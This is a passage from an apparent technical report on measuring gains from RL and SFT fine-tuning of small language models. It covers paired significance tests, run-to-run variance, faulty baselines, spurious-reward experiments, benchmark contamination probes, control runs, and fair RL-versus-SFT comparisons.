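By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant, since chance alone produces a difference that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This result only just qualifies. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 5.7%, slightly too high. For the confidence interval, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of fine-tuning across languages, uses

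SE = √( (b + c) − (c − b)² / n ) / n

where c is the number of newly solved questions and b the number of newly failed ones. In the example the standard error is 3.3 points, so the real gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 13.2 points.

The evidence for the same gain can be much stronger or weaker, depending on how many questions changed in each direction. With 30 questions newly solved and 10 newly failed, the gain is still 6.7 points but z is 3.2. With 140 newly solved and 120 newly failed, z is only 1.2. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the two averages. If the scores in the first example were 50% and 56.7%, a test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a z of 1.6, and the developer would conclude that the difference might well be chance. In the cross-lingual study, with 100 questions per language, the paired standard errors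 were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more worthwhile, because sampling is often the larger part of the uncertainty that remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models near 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem in the paired comparison typically lowers this to 2 to 4 points. A developer who can't get more test questions should therefore sample several answers to each one from both models and compare the models question by question.

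### Repeating the training

All of this applies to a particular trained model, and a company choosing a model to install may need nothing more. The claim that one method works better than another is harder to support, because training also involves chance. A different training seed changes the order of the examples or the rollouts that the model samples, and so produces a different model. *RLiD* (2026), a paper on RL for language agents, warns that testing one trained model with three sampling seeds is no substitute for three training runs.

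*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO scored 8.6% on AIME problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1), and GRPO scored 7.6%. In two more pairs of training runs with other seeds, GRPO was ahead by 0.1 and 0.5 points. With 256 attempts (pass@256), Cue-GRPO led in all three pairs, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Its advantage with many attempts is therefore reasonably well supported, but there is no sign of a dependable advantage with one.

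The number of runs needed to support a claim depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives about 16 runs per method for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and nearly 100 for 2. With three runs per method, a developer can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Scores often vary less than that. *SD-Search* (2026) reports five training runs for each of three methods of teaching Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search tool. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

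Changing only the seed can also miss most of the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used eight seeds with each of three independently drawn sets of training data. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the choice of training data and from differences that neither factor explained. In one setting the results fell into two separate clusters, which became visible only with the tenth run.

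Selecting the best of several results turns this variation into an apparent gain. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during training, tests each once on AIME 2024 and reports the highest score. If the checkpoints are equally good, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The distilled model's standard deviation is 4.8 points, so selection alone would add about 7 points, almost as much as DeepScaleR's lead. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on separate validation questions and using the test questions only once. Similarly, *RLiD* also reports the average of its two later training runs alone, because the first run helped select the recipe.

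### Starting models that score too low

Repeated runs and paired tests don't help if the starting model's score is wrong. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores reported in seven popular RL papers with those in the models' official releases or in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most cases the paper's score was considerably lower, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained model did under standard settings.

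One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, is best known for reporting gains from random rewards. It also reported that RL with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, from about 49% to about 78%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before training. If the trained model's score is right, more than half of the reported gain came from the low baseline.

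A reader objected that a better test setup might raise both scores, and that if it added 15 points to each, the gain would be as large as before. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that retesting all the models would be better, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They added that two other papers also reported a score of about 64% for the untrained model. Their main point was that if different test settings can raise the score this much, a similar rise after RL is weak evidence of better reasoning. The reader settled on the milder conclusion that the papers contained too little evidence for readers to be confident in their claims.

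The re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues includes three other RL-trained descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all tested in the same way as the untrained model. They scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, close to the 78% in *Spurious Rewards*. The trained models therefore scored about the same in both setups, while the untrained model scored 15 points higher in the better one. The comparison is indirect because these are different training runs, but it suggests that the better setup mainly helps the untrained model, and that RL with correct rewards added roughly 12 to 15 points here, about half of what *Spurious Rewards* reported.

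Several test settings can create a false gain because they lower the starting model's score, and training can make a model less sensitive to them.

The prompt template is the fixed text around each question, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. RL trains the model thousands of times on the same template. If the developer then tests both the original and the trained model with that template, some of the gain may come from learning the template.

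Answer extraction has a similar effect. If the script accepts only boxed answers, RL quickly teaches the model to use the box, because the reward depends on it, while the starting model loses marks for correct answers outside it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an extreme formatting failure in *GEPA*. When they added irrelevant facts to an otherwise normal prompt, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction, copied word for word, instead of an answer. Reading a few dozen of the starting model's "wrong" answers is a quick way to check a baseline for such problems.

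Token limits favour models that write shorter answers. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, the distilled 1.5B starting model's median answer to an AIME 2024 problem was 16,363 tokens long, and DeepScaleR's was 9,780. A limit of 16,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the starting model's answers, most of them before the final result, while DeepScaleR would finish most of its answers. Shorter answers reduce the cost of computation, but a developer who reports only accuracy under that limit would make the difference in length look like a difference in mathematical ability.

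A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each question. In one run of *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the GRPO-trained model scored 8.4% with one attempt and 18.5% with four. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers give the RL-trained model many attempts per question and the base model only one or a few. They recommend giving both models the same number of attempts under the same settings, and plotting how the scores change as that number grows. The gap between reported and re-measured scores was 15.8 points for Open-RS3, 7.9 for STILL-3 and 4.6 for DeepScaleR. Tu and colleagues caution that different metrics explain part of these gaps. Some re-measured scores were also higher than reported. The first Nemotron model scored 8.7 points lower than reported on one mathematics test but 6.4 points higher on another.

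A model can also score higher by answering questions it used to decline. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 103. On the questions both answered, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right 12.5% of the time and the reasoning model 10.0%. Some of the extra guesses will be right, so the overall score can rise while the model becomes less reliable. A distilled model trained with SFT showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to RL.

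Differences in hardware and software can also shift scores by several points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. One 7B model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. A starting model's score from another paper is therefore a poor baseline, and the developer should run both the starting model and the trained model on the same machines with the same code.

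### Baselines that need no training

Even a correctly measured starting model may be the wrong comparison if the prompt barely explains the task. The simplest remedy is few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples before the question and requires no training. Chandak and colleagues argue that RL should at least beat this baseline before anyone claims that it improved reasoning.

Worked examples in the prompt can raise a score by as much as fine-tuning typically does. *IRC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify people, places and other things from indirect clues in personal recollections. Adding worked examples raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 35.1% to 41.1%. The model solved 400 questions it had failed before and failed 120 it had solved, which gives a z of about 12. The 6-point gain is slightly smaller than the 6.7 points in the earlier example, but it was measured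 on more than 4,000 questions and is real beyond reasonable doubt.

Prompt optimisation automates the search for better instructions and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues' method, GEPA, starts with a simple prompt and runs the model on a few training examples. A language model then reads the outputs, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt to avoid the mistakes. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set. Each new round starts from a prompt that has the best score so far on at least one validation example, so GEPA can keep developing several approaches.

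The researchers compared the method with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. The scores are in per cent.

| Task | Original prompt, no training | GRPO | GEPA prompt, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
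| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA averaged about 3,900 rollouts per task, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO led only on AIME 2025, by 6 points, which is fewer than two of the 30 problems.

The result is weaker evidence about the limits of RL than the averages suggest. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA, and a different reward or longer training might have achieved more. The original prompts were also very short. For one step of HotpotQA, the prompt only named the two inputs and asked for a query. The optimised prompt explained that the query should look for documents the first search missed, and described how to write it. A model given the original prompt had to guess this, so its score partly measured how well it guessed.

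That is why an optimised prompt matters as a baseline. Suppose a developer fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA and raised its score from 42% to 57%. With enough questions, the 15-point gain would be statistically significant, yet the original model with better instructions would still score 5 points higher. Fine-tuning might still be worthwhile if it removed the need for long instructions and worked examples, which add to the cost of every request. The developer could then claim that fine-tuning made the model cheaper to run, but not that it was more accurate than better prompting.

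## Can a score rise although the training taught nothing about the task?

A better prompt can raise a score without changing the model. Training can have much the same effect by changing how a model answers without making it any better at the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper with the low baseline described above, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the scores of small mathematics models by training them with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer.

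### A reward decided by coin toss

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and changed little except the reward between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
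| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The random reward took longer than the others to raise the score, but it did so at almost any reward probability. Scores also rose by 15 to 20 points when each answer had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of being rewarded. When the chance was zero, all the advantages were zero, so the model did not change.

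The researchers then repeated the runs on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the models did, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

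### Habits that training amplifies

With random rewards, GRPO gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most rewarded answers are right, most penalised answers are right too. The share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that stops an answer from contributing once its probability has moved too far. Above the upper limit, clipping removes updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never leaves it with only downward updates. For a token that starts at 0.02, this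 happens above 0.024. Over many updates, the model should therefore come to favour the outputs it already produced most often.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards amplified this habit, eventually raising the share of answers with code to 95.6%. To test whether code helps, the researchers made the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

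Code explains only part of the gains. When the format reward also required an answer without Python, it no longer improved scores, but the incorrect reward with the same restriction still worked as well on MATH-500 as before. A reward for avoiding heavy repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the rest. Some models have habits that lower their scores. An SFT version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse with code than without it. The format reward alone lowered this model's score, but combining it with a ban on Python raised the score by 8.9 points.

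The evidence for clipping as the cause is weaker. Random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, but the runs without it were erratic, and some improved by chance. The runs that avoided clipping through different batch sizes also made only an eighth as many updates.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same 7B model. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely than PPO and GRPO, left the score flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably under random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good options and no language model, and it drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start. These results support the idea that GRPO favours what the model already tends to do, and they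 make a single run with random rewards hard to interpret.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to serve as a learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. So clipping probably shifts training towards answers the model already favours, but how much of the 21-point rise it caused is still disputed.

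### Memorised test questions

The test questions may also have been in the model's pretraining data. That data includes a large part of the public web, where benchmark questions often appear with their solutions. A developer who never trained on test questions (doing so is a separate problem, discussed later) can still inherit contamination from the starting model.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for it with a partial-prompt probe:

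1. Cut each benchmark question off after 60% of its length.
2. Give the model the fragment without a chat template, and let it continue with the most likely token each time.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the missing text exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the right answer to the full question.
5. Repeat with questions published after the model, and with a model from another family.

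One fragment reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
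| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. The fifth step matters because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. When given 80% of the text, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions, and each model completed 5% of the LiveMathBench questions.

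A high score on the probe is strong evidence that the model saw the questions, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers depend on that exposure. A low score doesn't rule out exposure, since the model may have read a translation or paraphrase and be unable to reproduce the original wording. Newly written questions avoid both problems because the model can't have seen them in any form.

Wu and colleagues therefore generated random arithmetic problems, with chains of up to 20 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers are long decimals that the model rarely gets exactly right, so the reward depended on how close it came. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training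 unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

The researchers conclude that spurious rewards work on Qwen mainly because of memorisation. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because long decimal arithmetic is not only newer to the model than competition mathematics but also a different kind of task. For example, writing code without running it may help less when the arithmetic itself is hard.

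Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the question and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which restored the newly correct answers. The results suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, the researchers could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions.

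The study adds causal evidence that a specific part of the network produces these gains. Its evidence that the gains come from memory is weaker, because it classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any question the model newly solved by writing code. MinervaMath is another reason for caution. Yan and colleagues chose it as one of their two contaminated tests because the score rose so sharply, yet the same model completed only one of its 272 questions in the partial-prompt probe.

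### The strength of the starting model

Memorisation alone cannot explain gains from random rewards on new questions or in uncontaminated models. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models as well as for Qwen. Their models include distilled ones, which may be why their results differ from those of Shao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do damage when they reward wrong answers, which a strong model gives less often. This explains why a strong model avoids harm better than it explains why the model improves.

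In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this account with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later phase with more curated and task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic school mathematics problems. The researchers gave the answers random rewards, then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. Scores are in per cent.

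| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more even with identical answers and rewards. The number of wrong answers that earned a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues call the missing factor reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind and amount of training. A model's current score doesn't measure this. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

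Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, training with random rewards raised a checkpoint's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, the score never went above 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it evidently led the model to produce the kind of answer that training could reinforce.

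These gains occurred on newly generated problems, so recall of test questions can't explain them. But the most striking figures come from the best of 16 or 32 runs, and the average gains are much smaller. The run that reached 80% belongs to a group that gained 4.5 points on average. Whether a gain comes from memorised answers or a latent skill matters to anyone who will use the model on new questions, because memorised answers won't help there.

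*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests when to expect such results. It examined several surprising claims about RL, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that rewards needn't be very accurate. Many of these results appeared only when the starting model already had a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the model little, while standard RL still worked. This fits the OLMo results, in which random rewards did not help the final base model on competition problems but did help a mid-training checkpoint on school problems.

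Unlike a random reward, an inaccurate one can still favour right answers on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. At 50%, where right and wrong answers earn the same on average, the model learned nothing.

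### Output format and skill

The low starting score of 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* came from Qwen's default prompt. With a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text in the prompt, the model scored 68.8% before RL, within 2 points of its score after training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the performance it already had without the official chat template.

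A developer can separate format from skill by recording two numbers, the share of answers in the required format (f) and the accuracy among those answers (a). If the grader marks every other answer wrong, then

score = f × a

gain = (f₁ − f₀) × a₀ + f₁ × (a₁ − a₀)

where 0 stands for before training and 1 for after. The first term is the gain from format, and the second is the gain from answering more accurately.

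Suppose the delivery company's model writes a valid function call for 60% of messages before training, and 75% of those calls are correct, so its score is 45%. After training, 98% of its calls are valid and 80% of those are correct, which gives a score of 78.4%. Of the 33.4-point gain, 28.5 points come from better formatting and 4.9 from more of the valid calls being correct. The company may value both gains, because its software can't execute an invalid call.

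The same calculation shows that the placeholder prompt improved more than the format of the responses. Shao and colleagues report that a script could extract an answer from 78.9% of responses with the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder. Accuracy among those responses was therefore 62.6% with the default prompt and 81.8% with the placeholder. Format accounts for only about 3 of the 19 points gained, so the rest must come from a change in how the model worked through the problems, such as its use of code.

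The split can mislead if the answers that newly comply with the format belong to easier or harder questions than the rest. It is safer to regrade both models' answers, either with a lenient grader or by hand on a sample, and count every correct answer regardless of its form. Any remaining gain doesn't come from format. The notation of an answer can matter as much as a missing box. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. A model trained against one of these checkers can raise its score by learning which notation the checker accepts.

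### A control run

A more general remedy is to repeat the training with a reward that can't teach the task. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard control. The developer keeps the starting model, the prompts, the number of rollouts and steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and replaces the real reward with a coin toss or with a reward for format alone. The control's gain is then subtracted from the gain with the real reward:

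credit = (score with real reward − starting score) − (score with control reward − starting score)

Subtracting the control's gain from the gain with correct rewards cancels out the starting score, so a badly measured baseline can't inflate the result. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the gain attributable to correct rewards is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points when the control is the random reward, and 15.3 points when it is the format reward. On AIME 2024, the gain over random rewards is 5.1 points, or about one and a half problems.

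The difference in final score between training with correct rewards and training with random ones measures what the correct reward added to the score, but not everything the model may have learned from it. With random rewards, the model came to write code in nearly every answer, whereas with correct rewards it first wrote more code and then less, as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Two runs can thus reach similar scores in different ways, and the difference in scores may miss part of what the correct reward taught. It helps to compare which questions improved as well as the total scores. On LiveMathBench, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained slightly, Yan and colleagues found that the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and they suggest format as the likely reason.

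The developer needs several seeds for both rewards and should also test all the models on newly written questions. If the original test is contaminated, a correct reward may be better than a random one at bringing out memorised answers. A developer who subtracts the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain would then mistake this recall for learning.

A control run takes as much compute as the run it checks. In *Spurious Rewards*, each run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. But most of the gains from the format reward came within the first 50 steps, so a short run can reveal a format effect. The starting model's pass@k indicates how much the score could rise without the model learning anything new about the task. If the delivery company's model already gets most messages right at least once in eight attempts, a control is well worth running.

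SFT needs a control for the same reasons. Mao and colleagues ran SFT with the numbers masked and found a similar ordering of the OLMo checkpoints, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to RL. As a control, the delivery company could pair each message with a valid call from a different message. A model trained on those pairs can learn the format and the function names, but not which call a message requires.

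## Which method has done better in fair comparisons on small models?

Finding out whether RL or SFT teaches a model more requires training the same starting model both ways, with comparable data and computation. A control run can only show that a reward or a set of examples taught the model something about the task. Many published scores come from models that weren't matched this way. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, the SFT models had stronger teachers and more data than the RL models. RL often does better in experiments that come closer to a fair comparison, especially on tests that differ from the training task, but its lead shrinks a lot when SFT uses better examples or stops earlier.

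### Where the idea that RL generalises comes from

The belief that RL teaches a skill while SFT teaches a model to repeat its examples comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The study trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow written directions through city streets.

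The researchers trained the model under one rule and tested it under another. In the card task, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt explained the rule each time. The researchers also changed what the model saw, switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. SFT and RL continued from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and both methods used the same amount of computation for the rule changes.

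| Test (scores in per cent) | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new commands | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

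RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but some of these differences are small. The percentages for the text version of the card game fit a test of 234 hands. If so, RL gained 8 hands, which could easily be chance, and SFT lost 19, which is probably not. The last row fits a test of just 18 routes, of which the model would have completed 3 before training, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

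Poor navigation alone can't explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, because guessing among a few commands would score higher than 1.3%. The model probably kept answering with compass directions, as all its training examples did. This is a real but narrow failure, and training on examples that followed several different rules might have prevented it.

RL also depended on SFT in this experiment. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. RL helped more when the model had more chances during training to revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. The score under the new card values rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half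 a point with one round.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the card game in text and tested checkpoints from throughout the SFT stage. Under the new card values, Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 19.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. In both cases, RL did no better than stopping SFT early would have. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores abilities lost during prolonged SFT.

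The evidence for this is thin. The paper is an unfinished draft, and Qwen's loss and recovery comes to about six hands. The researchers also picked the early checkpoint because it scored highest under the new values, which makes it look slightly better than it is. But Llama's drop is large enough to take seriously, and it means RL can look good in a comparison simply because SFT ran for too long. Scores under the original rule won't reveal the problem, because they kept rising while scores under the new values fell.

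### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Part of RL's advantage could come from learning from more answers, and Hou and colleagues tested how much. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics problems, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general ones, which covered science, planning, Chinese-language exams and everyday reasoning. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8.

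The first SFT runs used one correct answer per problem. Training on about 15,600 answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, brought the mathematics average to 50.3. Training on about 14,500 answers from the model just trained with RL brought it to 51.3. Both results are level with RL. On the general tests, however, the two SFT models averaged only 34.9 and 38.7, as the common view predicts.

The researchers then enlarged the SFT data in steps. When SFT had as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,600, it came close to RL on the general tests. In the last step, they added about 98,600 wrong answers to match the total number of rollouts, about 138,000. The table gives the general averages for different mixtures of the two sources.

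| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | Same number of answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| *For comparison: RL* | | *43.8* |

The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the standard error of that difference is also about 0.6 and each condition had only one training run, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. A more serious limitation is that 90% of the mixture's answers came from the RL-trained model. Its result therefore depends partly on RL, and a developer would have to complete the RL run before collecting the SFT data. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, which don't require the developer to run RL, SFT scored 7 points lower than RL despite the matched budget.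 The gap was smaller for a second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL averaged 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers 42.1 and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers 39.7.

The wrong answers may have helped because much of their reasoning was sound. Hou and colleagues had two larger models check a sample of them, and the models rated the steps right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4. Variety seems to matter more than correctness. Training three times on the 39,600 correct answers took nearly as much computation as training once on all 138,000, but gave a lower general average. The larger dataset also contained more ways of solving problems. A language model identified 138 methods in the answers, such as symmetry arguments and proof by contradiction. Using one answer per problem covered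 101 of these methods, and using eight covered 132.

The researchers also proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that SFT fails on methods that are rare in its training examples, while RL learns all the methods about equally. However, the proof assumes that RL optimises the exact expected reward, whereas real RL has to come across a rare method by sampling before it can reinforce it.

Answer format may also have distorted the comparison. MMLU-Pro, one of the general tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce a score that low, so the scoring script probably couldn't find most of the model's answers. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between this model and the RL-trained one. On the other ten tests, the averages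 are 37.5 for the untrained model, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained model's answers and 44.7 for RL. RL still leads SFT on these ten tests, but by 1.5 to 3 points instead of the 5 to 9 points when all the tests are included.

Format might also explain why a small share of answers from the RL-trained model helped so much. With the matched budget, the average rose from 36.7 to 41.3 when these answers replaced a tenth of Qwen3-14B's. That tenth could be enough to teach the model where to put its answer. Regrading the responses with a script that is lenient about format would show whether format explains the gain.

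### Models with half a billion parameters

RL's lead looks much larger in *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Zhuang, Ma and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 7,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. SFT used worked solutions, distillation used solutions written by a stronger model, and RL used GRPO with 16 rollouts and a reward for format and correctness. Scores are in per cent.

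| Training | Instruction-tuned model, GSM8K | Instruction-tuned model, MATH-500 | Base model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 31.4 | No answers found |
| SFT | 30.9 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| Distillation | 42.3 | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| RL | 54.0 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 45.5 | 13.8 | Training collapsed |
| Distillation, then RL | Training collapsed | Training collapsed | 29.6 |

RL alone scored highest in every column. It raised the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K score by 8.5 points, a gain too large to be due to chance on a test of more than 1,300 questions. On MATH-500 it raised the score by one point, or five questions, so there is little sign that the improvement carried over to harder problems.

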